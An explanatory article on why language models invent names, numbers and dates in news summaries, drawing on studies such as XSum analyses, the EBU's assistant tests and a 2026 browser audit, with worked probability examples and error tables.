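# Why language models invent names, numbers and dates in news summaries

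## What is an invented detail in a news summary?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People use such models to summarise news articles. Sometimes a sentence in the summary reads smoothly and stays on topic but contains a surname, a date or a sum of money that the article does not support. Researchers call this hallucination. The term first appeared in computer vision, where it had a more positive sense and referred to techniques for filling in plausible detail in an image (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*). Translation researchers then used it for output unrelated to the input, and summarisation researchers for anything the article does not support. Many people now use it for any fluent falsehood. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues,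 2025) traces this change in meaning.

A summary's specifics are its names, numbers, dates, percentages and sums of money. A program that summarizes an article (the source) by copying whole sentences from it has little opportunity to invent specifics. Invented specifics appear mainly in abstractive summaries, which a model writes in new wording.

### How a model writes a summary

The model receives the source as a sequence of tokens, units of text that may be whole words or parts of words. Its developers fix the list of possible tokens in advance. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) tested systems with lists of roughly 30,000 to 50,000 tokens. A common word usually has its own token, while a model may have to assemble a rare surname from two or three.

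Given the source, the model computes a probability for every token on the list as the possible first token of the summary. A decoding procedure then turns those probabilities into a choice. It may take the likeliest token, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Another method, beam search, carries several partial summaries forward at once and keeps the ones with the highest total probability. The chosen token joins the summary, the model recomputes all the probabilities with that token now part of its input, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. If S is the source and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the summary, the probability of the whole summary is a product:

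P(y₁, …, yₙ | S) = P(y₁ | S) × P(y₂ | y₁, S) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, S)

The same arithmetic applies to a single name. Suppose, with made-up figures, that after "Zac" the piece "Gold" has a probability of 0.9, and that after "Zac Gold" the piece "smith" has 0.8 and "win" has 0.05. "Goldsmith" then has a probability of 0.72 and "Goldwin" 0.045, so a decoder that draws at random would write "Goldwin" about one time in twenty. The mistake can also happen without random drawing. One of the systems in the 2020 study used beam search and did write "Zac Goldwin".

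When a language model writes a summary, no step checks the finished sentence against the source. The model produces correct and invented surnames in the same way, using probabilities that depend on both the article and the knowledge stored in its weights during training. To measure the article's influence, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, compute the probability of a name twice, once from the rest of the summary alone and once with the source added. A large increase means that the article supplied evidence for the name. If the probability hardly changes, the article may have had little influence on the name.

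Until about 2022, most research used models fine-tuned for summarization, meaning they were trained further on examples of that one task. Each example paired an article with a reference summary, a human-written summary that researchers use to train a model or score its output. The two most widely used collections were XSum and CNN/DailyMail. XSum has 226,711 BBC articles and uses each article's own introductory sentence as the reference summary. CNN/DailyMail has longer articles, each paired with three or four highlight sentences written by editors.

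Today's general models instead follow an instruction such as "summarize the above article in three sentences", and need no special training on either collection. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared OpenAI's GPT-3, given an instruction, with fine-tuned models on 100 recent articles each from CNN and the BBC. Readers overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's summaries. The summaries also differed in how much specific detail they included. For a story on American mortgage rates, a model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail reported an average of 5.09% in the week ending June 2, a figure taken from the article. GPT-3 gave no figures and wrote that rates had fallen slightly but remained well above last year's. Across the CNN articles, the fine-tuned model produced 12.9 names, dates and figures per hundred words, and GPT-3 produced 10.5.

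A fine-tuned model imitates the reference summaries it trained on, so if those summaries mention things the article leaves out, the model learns to do the same. Older findings about models trained to imitate BBC introductions therefore may not apply to models that follow instructions.

### Unsupported, unfaithful, untrue

A detail in a summary is unsupported if the source neither states it nor allows a reader to infer it. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) includes an example in which a model's summary gave the number of fugitives as three. The word "three" appears nowhere in the article, but the article describes the event fully enough for a reader to infer the number, so the detail is supported. Searching the article for the word would still have flagged it as unsupported.

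A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true. Unsupported content comes in two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination distorts information in the source, for instance by attaching one person's job to another. An extrinsic hallucination adds information that isn't in the source, which may be true or false.

Those two definitions follow Maynez and colleagues. In their survey, Ji and colleagues instead define intrinsic output as output that contradicts the source, and extrinsic output as output that can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. The two versions usually agree, but they can classify a wrong date differently. In one of the survey's examples, the source gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, and the summary gives 2021. Ji and colleagues call this error intrinsic because the summary contradicts the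 source. Under the older definitions, it looks extrinsic because "2021" appears nowhere in the source passage. The older definitions are more useful for finding causes because they classify a detail by where it came from.

### The London mayoral article

The BBC's 2015 story *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate* opened by saying that the MP would "contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives". In the XSum dataset, that sentence became the reference summary, and models received the rest of the story. The remaining text begins with an unnamed MP who felt "honoured" after winning 70% of 9,227 votes. It later names Goldsmith, his expected Labour rival, Sadiq Khan, and the mayor at the time, Boris Johnson, but it does not contain the year 2016.

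Maynez and colleagues printed five fine-tuned systems' summaries of this article. One system, which could copy words from the article as well as generate its own, began with "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". "Nigel" is extrinsic, since the article mentions nobody by that name. The leader of UKIP, a party that campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union, was then Nigel Farage, so "UKIP leader Nigel" probably appeared many times in the BBC stories the model was trained on. The article does mention UKIP, because Goldsmith hoped to win over its supporters. Calling him a UKIP politician therefore misuses source material, and the phrase "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" contains errors of both kinds.

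Another system wrote of "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" and a bid to become Labour's candidate. The surname is extrinsic and false: there was no such MP. A third called Khan a "former London mayor". Khan is in the article and so is the office, but nothing there connects them in that way, which makes the error intrinsic. It was also untrue, as Khan had never held the post and would first win it at the election in question. (By the survey's wording this one is awkward. The article identifies Johnson as the current mayor and is silent on earlier ones, so strictly it does not contradict the claim.)

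The sentence about "Zac Goldwin" also dates the election to 2016. The year is correct and matches what the BBC's journalist had written, but it is unsupported because the article does not state it, and Maynez and colleagues class it as an extrinsic hallucination. One could quibble with this, because the article mentions that Johnson would step down "next year", and a reader who knew the publication date could work out the year. No definition fully settles how much outside knowledge a reader may use before an inference stops counting as an inference from the source.

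So a detail can be factual without being faithful. It can also be faithful but false, if the source is wrong. For example, the copy of the article in the 2020 paper gives the turnout in Labour's contest as "87.884", with a full stop where the BBC page has a comma. A summary saying that about 88 people voted would be faithful to that copy but false. Evaluations of news summaries mostly rule this case out by assuming that the article is correct, as Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) do in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*.

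### Is a true addition an error?

Researchers disagree about details like "2016". Maynez and colleagues hold that hallucinations "are acceptable if they lead to better summaries" that remain factual. They argue that people draw on what they know when they write summaries, and that some understanding of the game improves a sports report. Cao and colleagues agree and give an example where the addition clearly helps. A BBC article on the migrant crisis refers to "Mr Juncker", and a model's summary introduces him as European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The source gives neither his title nor his first name, but a reader who has only the summary needs both.

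*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, uses a strict standard. In its test of document-based answers, which includes summarisation, the model gets a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document. Two other language models judge the response. The whole response counts as "not accurate" if any informative claim in it lacks grounding in what the model was given, even if the claim is true. Ji and colleagues report that most of the literature treats additions warily because they can't be verified from the source and so carry a risk.

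Part of this disagreement is about the task rather than the word "error". The FACTS instruction forbids outside knowledge, so adding even a true date violates it. The XSum models had no such instruction, and their reference summaries were full of outside knowledge. Qi and colleagues constructed two summaries of a source about a woman in custody in Belfast, which does not explain where Belfast is. One summary adds that it is a city of the United Kingdom, the other that it is a city in America. Both additions are errors under the strict rule against outside knowledge. The permissive rule allows the first because it is true, but a judge has to know some geography to apply that rule.

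The choice of rule also changes how many details count as errors. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar details in 800 summaries that a fine-tuned BART model wrote for XSum articles. The source supported 67.7% of them. Another 15.5% were true additions, 14.8% were additions that were false or that the annotators could not confirm, and 1.9% misused something in the article. Nearly a third of the details were errors under the strict rule, which counts every addition as an error, and about a sixth were errors under the permissive rule, which accepts true additions.

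That finding seems at odds with the 2020 study, in which more than 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Different models account for some of the gap, but the unit of counting probably matters too. Maynez and colleagues had annotators judge each summary as a whole and mark it as factual only if they found evidence for everything in it. The sentence with "Zac Goldwin" and "2016" would be marked false, even though the date is correct. The later study judged each detail separately, so it would count the date as correct.

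Liu and colleagues try to get past the dispute by requiring evaluators to specify what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which authority takes precedence when two conflict. The evaluator then labels each claim in the output true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In their news example, a company reported revenue of $2.1 billion against an expected $2.3 billion, and the summary includes the claim that it beat expectations. If the article is the only authority, the revenue figure is true and the claim about expectations is false.

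"2016" is harder to classify in this scheme. The article neither gives the year nor rules it out, which suggests that the claim is "unknown" and therefore not a hallucination. But the example also stipulates that the article is a complete account of events, and if "complete" is taken literally, anything missing from the article is false. Under the framework, an evaluator must choose between these readings, which is useful, but the framework gives no reason to prefer either.

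Whether to count a correct detail that isn't in the article, such as "2016", as invented depends on the purpose. There is good reason not to count it when judging whether a summary will mislead readers. But anyone trying to explain the errors should count it, because whether a detail is true reveals little about how the model produced it. In the same sentence, the model added the correct year and an MP who doesn't exist, neither of which was in the article.

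## Which details go wrong, and how often?

Wrong names and figures in summaries follow a few patterns. One model put "Nigel" in front of Goldsmith's surname, which is a familiar kind of error. The examples researchers published in 2020 look much like those from 2026, although far stronger models produced the later ones.

### The recurring patterns

A wrong value sometimes comes from a different event in the same article. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) includes a model's summary of a BBC story about a volcanic eruption in Indonesia. Rescue teams were still searching for victims, and the article also mentioned that an eruption of the same volcano had killed more than a dozen people in 2014. The summary describes the new eruption as "killing at least 11 people and injuring at least 20 others". Zhao and colleagues trace these figures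 to the 2014 eruption. However, "more than a dozen" means at least 13, so the model may have carried over only the fact that there was a death toll and generated a different number.

Other values have no visible origin in the article. A second BBC story was about a fraud against customers of TalkTalk, a British telecoms company. Three insiders described the operation, and one victim had lost 5,000 (presumably pounds; the currency sign is missing). The summary correctly counted three whistleblowers, but added that the scam had "conned hundreds of TalkTalk customers out of more than 100,000". Nothing in the passage that Zhao and colleagues quote supports either figure. The figures also don't fit the one loss the passage gives, because if that loss was typical, two hundred victims would have lost a million.

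The jump from 5,000 to 100,000 also changes the scale, from one person's loss to everybody's. Units can change too. In the third example from Zhao and colleagues, the British government and the doctors' union had agreed to keep negotiating until Wednesday, but in the summary the talks were "extended for a second day". This replaces a deadline with a count of days, which is correct only if the talks began on a particular date.

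A model can keep a surname but attach the wrong first name, job or party. One model wrongly described Goldsmith as the leader of UKIP. Job titles also go out of date. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters tested four AI assistants for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). In late May, five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT named him as the current pope in answer to a question from the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Microsoft's Copilot made the same mistake, even though its answer also gave the date of his death. ChatGPT also described Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general after both had left office. The assistants were answering questions, not summarising a given article, but a summariser that adds a title to a bare surname runs the same risk.

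In the last pattern, the summary credits correct details to the wrong person or organisation. *Mitigating Intrinsic Named Entity-Related Hallucinations of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Shen, Liang and Xuan, 2023) gives an example from CNN/DailyMail. The article credited a count of 310,000 dead in Syria's civil war to the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, and a lower estimate of at least 220,000 to the United Nations. The summary began "U.N.: More than 310,000 people have been killed in Syria". The EBU study found a similar error in ChatGPT, which credited President Zelensky with calling a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States "balanced and fair". The article ChatGPT cited correctly attributed the words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister.

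### A typology of errors

These patterns mostly describe where the wrong value came from. Researchers more often sort errors by which part of the sentence is wrong, using a scheme called FRANK. Pagnoni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, based it on frame semantics, a linguistic theory that treats a statement as an action or relation, its participants, and its circumstances. For example, an article might report that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Changing "approved" to "rejected" in the summary would be a relation error. Replacing the Ebola vaccine with a COVID-19 vaccine would be an entity error, a category that also covers wrong attributes of a participant. Changing the date to 2014 would be a circumstance error, as would any other wrong time or place.

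All three occur within a single statement. FRANK also includes discourse errors, which occur in the links between statements, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person or a false claim about what caused what. The remaining level covers content that a reader cannot verify from the article. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) reports that annotators applied the scheme to 2,250 summaries, 1,250 from CNN/DailyMail and 1,000 from XSum.

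*HALoGEN* (2025), a study of hallucination in several kinds of task, used FRANK's categories to label cases where newer models had misused material in the source. Wrong entities and wrong relations were common, and grammatical errors were rare. Content from outside the source appeared in 17 cases, mostly from smaller models, and 11 of those came from one such model, OLMo 7B Instruct. This is a small sample, but it suggests that as models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors comes from mishandling the article rather than adding to it.

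FRANK is less useful for finding causes, because one category can cover different failures. A wrong year can be a circumstance error whether the model took it from another paragraph or from what it learned in training.

### Wrong values of the right kind

In most of these examples, the wrong value is the same kind of thing as the right one. The model replaced one body that publishes casualty figures with another, and a minister with the president she served under. Stoltenberg really had run NATO. This is unsurprising because models choose each word based on probabilities, and after "killing at least", nearly all the probability goes to numbers.

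The strongest current models also get details wrong. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models from the spring of 2026 the text of their own unpublished paper and asked each for an abstract of 100 to 200 words. They told the models to keep the paper's quantities intact and to add no claims. Each model made at least one mistake, for a total of eight. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the paper has eight linguistic measures, when it has seven. It also replaced the paper's statistic for agreement between annotators, Krippendorff's alpha, with a different one, Cohen's kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the name of a fact-checking method from FaStFact to "FactCheck". Qwen3.5 reported that the gap between human and model summaries on one method ranged from 0.08 to 0.13, but the paper gives only a single range, 0.04 to 0.13, for four methods together.

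These eight errors are only illustrations, and a research paper differs from a news story. Nobody seems to have measured how often a wrong detail is the same kind of detail as the correct one, and researchers may prefer to publish the plausible errors. There are also exceptions, such as Gemini's answer about how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, which listed "fentanyl-related items" among the goods affected. Fentanyl trafficking was the reason given for the tariffs, but they did not target goods containing the drug.

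### Errors that reached readers

Some of the mistakes in the EBU study could have done real damage, including one that only reversed the order of two events. Peter Sullivan, a British man, had his murder conviction overturned after more than 38 years in prison. ChatGPT wrote that the police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way. A BBC journalist judged the sentence "materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and serious enough to bring an editorial complaint.

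In another test, Perplexity, an AI search service, was asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. It attributed three quotations to people or organisations who had not said those words. Two appear to be invented. The third gave the right name and figure but changed the wording. The head of the Unite union had complained of "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation", and Perplexity quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation".

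The *New York Times* made a similar mistake when it printed an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition, as a quotation from him. Tobitt (2026) reports the case in *AI journalism mistakes*, a running list kept by the trade publication *Press Gazette*. *The Daily Beast*, an American news site, tried AI for its "cheats", which are 150-word summaries of news stories. An error got through despite the experiment's safeguards, according to Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*.

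Lists of incidents can't show how common these errors are, because they contain only errors somebody noticed. Many of the cases in Tobitt's list are about other problems, such as fake authors or journalists who broke their employer's rules on AI. To measure the error rate, researchers need a sample of ordinary summaries, including those nobody complained about.

### The 2026 browser audit

The largest recent sample comes from web browsers that can summarise the open page. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot), Google Chrome (Gemini) and Perplexity's Comet. They chose political news published between January 2024 and June 2025 by 15 American outlets, five each on the left, in the centre and on the right. In February and March 2026, their software opened each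 live page in each browser and requested the standard summary, as an ordinary user would. All three browsers returned a usable summary for 13,777 articles, giving 41,331 summaries in total.

A language model, GPT-5.5, then split every summary into self-contained sentences and compared each with the article. A sentence counted as supported if the article backed every fact in it, contradicted if any fact conflicted with the article, and unverifiable if no fact conflicted but the article didn't back all of them. In an average summary, 82.8% of sentences were supported, 2.5% were contradicted and 14.7% were unverifiable.

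The browsers differed a good deal:

| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |

Edge scored best on individual sentences, but Comet had the most summaries without a flaw. Comet's summaries may be shorter, leaving fewer sentences that could contain an error, or its errors may be concentrated in fewer summaries. The article's subject mattered much less than the browser, with averages ranging only from 80.7% for stories about guns to 85.7% for stories about courts. The outlet's political leaning made no significant difference.

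These figures leave out summaries of pages that the browser may not have been able to read, where invention is especially likely. Some news sites blocked the automated browser with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, but Chrome sometimes produced a normal-looking summary anyway. Xia and colleagues wanted to measure summaries of articles, so they reasonably excluded these cases by comparing screenshots of the pages with a list of CAPTCHA phrases. They discarded more than 600 summaries from Chrome and fewer than ten each from Edge and Comet.

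An annotator also read 880 sentences from 90 summaries by hand and found 19 contradicted and 144 unverifiable. Xia and colleagues sorted the 163 by type:

| What was wrong | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Claim credited to the wrong person or group | 11 | 40 |
| Overclaiming or reading too much into the article | 0 | 37 |
| Inaccurate wording | 6 | 21 |
| Material from elsewhere on the webpage | 0 | 19 |
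| True background that the article lacks | 0 | 19 |
| Made-up claim | 1 | 8 |
| Correction of the article's own mistake | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 144 |

Nine sentences, about 1% of the total, contained a claim that the article neither stated nor implied. Each was in a different summary, so 10% of the 90 summaries had one. With so few summaries, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

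Some made-up claims involve motives rather than names or numbers. In one of the two examples that Xia and colleagues print, Trump had declined to give a start date for immigration raids, and the summary added that this was "due to security concerns". The other example is closer to an invented name or number, because the summary adds court proceedings in Michigan to a story that mentions only Trump's criminal trial in Manhattan.

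Wrong specifics also appear in the other rows. The largest class, both among contradictions and overall, is the claim credited to the wrong person or group. In one article, a rights advocate predicted that about 200 immigration agents would begin raids in Chicago before dawn, while local officials said only that they expected raids in several cities. The summary credited the whole prediction to "rights advocates and local officials". The number is correct, but the officials never gave it. Xia and colleagues describe most inaccuracies as relatively minor and count errors like this one among the mild ones, along with imprecise phrasing. That seems too lenient for news, where how far readers can trust a figure often depends on who gave it.

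They conclude that browser summaries are "broadly accurate" overall. That is fair for individual sentences but harder to accept for whole summaries, since one in ten of those read by hand contained something made up.

### Why other studies report different rates

In the EBU study, journalists judged 2,709 answers to 30 news questions, in 14 languages, from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included claims that the cited page did not support and claims with no source at all. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, ranging from 18% to 22% across the four assistants. The accuracy category covers wrong names, numbers and dates, but also misdescribed events and misquotation. The EBU described it as including "hallucinated and/or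 outdated information".

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues report a third set of figures, from five datasets, only one of which is news. The others contain Chinese web novels (CNNSum, despite its name), research papers rewritten for the public, recorded scientific talks and European Union laws. The news dataset, DiverseSumm, has 245 groups of articles, each about a single event. When the researchers checked summaries against these articles alone, the articles supported between 73.7% and 76.3% of the individual claims in the models' summaries and 81.6% of those in the human-written ones.

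One study found fault with a sixth of sentences, another with nearly half of answers, and the third with a quarter of claims. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Even within the browser audit, the rate depends on the type of error and on whether sentences or summaries are counted. Made-up claims appeared in 1% of the hand-read sentences and 10% of the hand-read summaries. Across the full set, contradictions made up 2.5% of sentences and failures of any kind made up 17%. Averaged over the three browsers, nearly three quarters of summaries had at least one sentence without full support. The EBU study likewise failed a whole answer if one aspect of it was seriously wrong.

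The tasks differed as well. A browser summarises the page that is open, while the EBU's assistants had to find their own sources, some of which were old. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 BBC article. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, against 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. Both answers are a single number, but the death toll had changed from day to day, so older articles gave older totals, while the number of host countries stayed at three. A model that summarises one article doesn't have to choose between totals from different days unless the article contains several. A model that summarises several articles, as in DiverseSumm, does have to choose.

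The EBU tests are also older. They ran about nine months before the audit, on models that their makers have since replaced, and the assistants had been getting better. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% in a similar BBC test in December 2024 to 25% in the BBC's part of the 2025 study. Gemini and Copilot improved, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not.

The results also depend on who or what judges the summaries. The EBU used journalists, who decided for themselves whether a problem was significant. They know the news well, but their employers compete with the assistants for readers. The audit used GPT-5.5, whose labels matched the human ones on 94% of the sentences that people also read. Two annotators who separately labelled 269 of those sentences agreed on 87%. Disagreements were far more common than contradictions, so small differences between studies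 mean little. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* used GPT-5.4 to check claims through four automatic methods. Nearly a fifth of the claims in human-written news summaries failed, which suggests that some failures are not errors, or that human summarisers also add and misstate things.

All of these figures are harder to interpret because some of the details added to summaries are true. The audit counted it as an error when a summary correctly described two stock indexes, the Sensex and the Nifty, as Indian, because the article had not said so. It also counted the correct title of a book by Anthony Fauci, the former American health official, as a contradiction, because the article had given a chapter title as the book's title. Excluding true background, material from elsewhere on the page and the corrected book title lowers the share of faulty sentences in the hand-read sample from 18.5% to about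 14%.

For some kinds of text, whether human writers or models score better can depend on how added details are judged. When Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues checked the rewritten research papers against only the originals, human writers scored worse than all five models. The writers' score improved when the checkers could also consult the web, because much of what they had added was true. On news, human writers scored better than the models with either method.

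### Names and numbers on their own

None of these studies gives a separate rate for names and numbers, and no count published in 2025 or 2026 seems to give one for news summaries. The closest count is an older one by Shen and colleagues, who examined 100 summaries from each of two fine-tuned versions of BART, a small model by today's standards. In the CNN/DailyMail summaries, they counted 25 errors involving names (including pronouns that referred to the wrong person), one wrong number and five wrong times. In the XSum summaries, they counted 24 errors involving names, 13 wrong numbers, nine wrong times and ten wrong places.

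Models got names wrong about equally often in both sets, but they got numbers wrong far more often in XSum. One reason may be that models trained on XSum learn to write sentences full of dates and counts. Zhao and colleagues found that 55% of XSum's summaries contain at least one quantity. Dates appear in 29% and plain counts in 25%, but sums of money in only 4% and percentages in 1%.

Cao and colleagues also studied BART on XSum, and their percentages work out at about 59 false, unconfirmed or misused details per 100 summaries. Shen and colleagues' errors in names, numbers, times and places add up to 56. The surprisingly close match may be partly luck, because the two teams disagree sharply about where the errors came from. Cao and colleagues found that almost all of them were additions from outside the article, while Shen and colleagues classed 23 of their 24 name errors as misuse of something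 inside it. Different labelling rules probably explain much of this disagreement, which is a reason for caution about any claim that one source of error dominates.

### How small error rates add up

A model can be very reliable on each detail and still produce many flawed summaries. Suppose that each specific has a probability p of being wrong, and that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. A summary with n specifics then contains at least one error with probability

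1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each specific detail is 99% reliable, 9.6% of summaries with ten such details will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Ten is a realistic number for a summary of about a hundred words, judging by GPT-3's summaries of CNN stories. With twenty details, the share of flawed summaries rises to 18%. To bring it down to 1% with ten details, each would have to be 99.9% reliable.

Real errors may not be independent. A confusing article could cause several at once, and then the same number of errors would affect fewer summaries. In the extreme case, where all ten specifics in a summary are either right or wrong together, only 1% of summaries would contain an error. The share is highest, at 10%, when every error falls in a different summary, so the independent case is close to the worst.

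The browser audit allows a rough test of whether errors cluster, though it counts sentences rather than individual specifics. The summaries read by hand averaged just under ten sentences, and about 1% of the sentences contained a made-up claim. If those claims fell at random, about 9.6% of summaries would contain at least one, and the annotator found one in 10%. Counting failures of every kind, 17% of sentences failed. If those failures fell at random, about 84% of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one, but the actual figure was about 74%. Differences in summary length explain some of that gap, and the rest suggests that ordinary inaccuracies cluster in certain summaries. The made-up claims show no such clustering, although nine cases are too few to be sure.

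## Do training examples teach models to add details the article lacks?

Fine-tuned models may learn from their reference summaries to invent details. Researchers have tested this explanation mainly on XSum, the BBC dataset that includes the story about Zac Goldsmith.

### The missing first sentence

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, wanted a dataset on which copying would fail. On older news datasets, abstractive models struggled to beat a program that just returned an article's first few sentences. For their dataset, XSum, they collected BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017 from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Each article began with an introductory sentence, usually written by the article's author. The page's code labelled this sentence as the introduction, so a program could extract it as the reference summary.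 The rest of the article, 431 words on average, became the source.

News writers often give a person's full name, or the key number, in the opening sentence and nowhere else. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2021) includes a training example about a rugby player. In the reference summary, Jack Lam, a flanker for Bristol, signs a two-year deal that keeps him at the Championship club until 2018. The rest of the article calls him Lam and never gives his first name, his club's league or the year 2018. It quotes him saying that two more years would take him to 30, so a careful reader might guess the length of the contract, but could not work out his first name.

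Narayan and colleagues found that about 36% of the words in XSum's references do not appear in the article, compared with 17% for both CNN and the Daily Mail and 23% for the *New York Times*. They counted the high figure in the dataset's favour, as a sign that the summaries were truly abstractive. That is partly right, but the count includes new facts as well as new wording, so adding the name "Jack" raises it just as much as using a synonym does.

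### How many references go beyond the article

Maynez and colleagues separated the two by hand. They took 500 XSum articles, each with its reference and the summaries of four fine-tuned models, and had three trained annotators judge each of the 2,500 pairs. The annotators marked the words that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common, so the figures are, if anything, low:

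| Summaries | Outside material (extrinsic) | Misused article material (intrinsic) | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 73.1% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Four models | 63.3% to 71.5% | 16.9% to 19.9% | 73.1% to 79.3% |

The totals are close, but the other two columns show that the models added outside material somewhat less often than the journalists had and misused the article more than twice as often. Imitation could explain the additions but not most of the misuse, because the references seldom contain it.

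Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and left the references out of their fact-check, but they found that most of the models' additions were false. A BBC reporter writes "Jack Lam" because the reporter knows who signed the contract. A model trained on that sentence learns to put a first name there, but without the reporter's knowledge it may supply the wrong one.

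*Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* examined the same 500 references and found outside entities, such as people and places, in 35.9% and outside numbers in 18.2%. Even if no reference had both, these would account for only 54.1% of the references. At least another 19% therefore had outside material of some other kind, such as a description of an event.

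Zhao and colleagues used a different method and found that fewer than 16% of the summaries in XSum's test set have quantity tokens that also appear in the article. Since about 55% of XSum's summaries contain a quantity, roughly 39% must contain one with no match, about twice the 18.2% above. The articles support some of those quantities in different words. For example, one article mentions "all three vehicles" and its summary describes a "three-car" crash. Dates may account for more of the gap, because Zhao and colleagues count them as quantities while the other study treats a year as an entity. The true share of reference summaries with an unsupported number or date is probably between the two figures.

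### Why training copies the habit

During fine-tuning, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability the model gives to each reference summary. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the training examples.

Suppose that 100 articles each give only a person's surname, and that 80 of their reference summaries add a first name. Let q be the probability that the model gives to adding one. The average loss for this choice is

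L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its slope, −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), is zero. This happens at q = 0.8, where the loss is about 0.50. A model that added a first name only 10% of the time would have a loss of 1.86, and one that never added a first name would have an infinite loss. The formula is the same whether or not the model has any information about what the name is.

The same rule applies to which name the model adds. If neither the article nor the model's stored knowledge points to a particular name, the loss is lowest when each name's probability matches how often it occurs in such references. Suppose the most common name is "Jack", at 4% of the added names. A model that samples from these probabilities will add a first name in 80% of its summaries, and at most 4% of those names will be right.

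Decoding also affects whether a guessed name appears in the summary. "Jack" has a probability of only 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, while going straight to the surname has a probability of 0.2. A decoder that always takes the most likely token would therefore write plain "Lam", even though the total probability of adding a first name is 0.8. Such a decoder tends to omit the first name when the probability is spread over many names, and to add one when the context makes a single name much more likely, as "UKIP leader" does for "Nigel". This may be one reason the four models added outside material less often than the journalists did.

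An experiment on question answering supports the derivation. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D. They made two versions of the training data, which differed only in the questions the model had been unable to answer beforehand. In one version, the correct answers to those questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, half were B and half were C. As new test questions became less familiar, the probabilities from the model trained on the first version approached an even split over the four letters, while those from the other model approached half B and half C. They call this default an intelligent "blind guess", which depends on the hard examples in the training data rather than on the question.

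### What happens when researchers remove the bad examples

If the references cause the additions, then cleaner references should reduce them. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tested this with a simple measure:

source precision = names in the summary that also appear in the source ÷ all names in the summary

In XSum's training set, 79.0% of the names in the reference summaries also appear in the article, compared with 96.5% for CNN/DailyMail. Nan and colleagues discarded every XSum article-summary pair whose summary had a name with no match in the article. This cut the training set by a third, from 203,540 pairs to 135,155. They then fine-tuned BART once on the full set and once on the cleaned one.

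In the first model's summaries, 6.4% of names did not appear in the source, compared with 1.8% in the second model's. The ROUGE scores hardly changed. One of the articles described a study of coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands. The first model compared them with people in the UK, a country the article does not mention. The second wrote only that the desire for coffee may be in our DNA.

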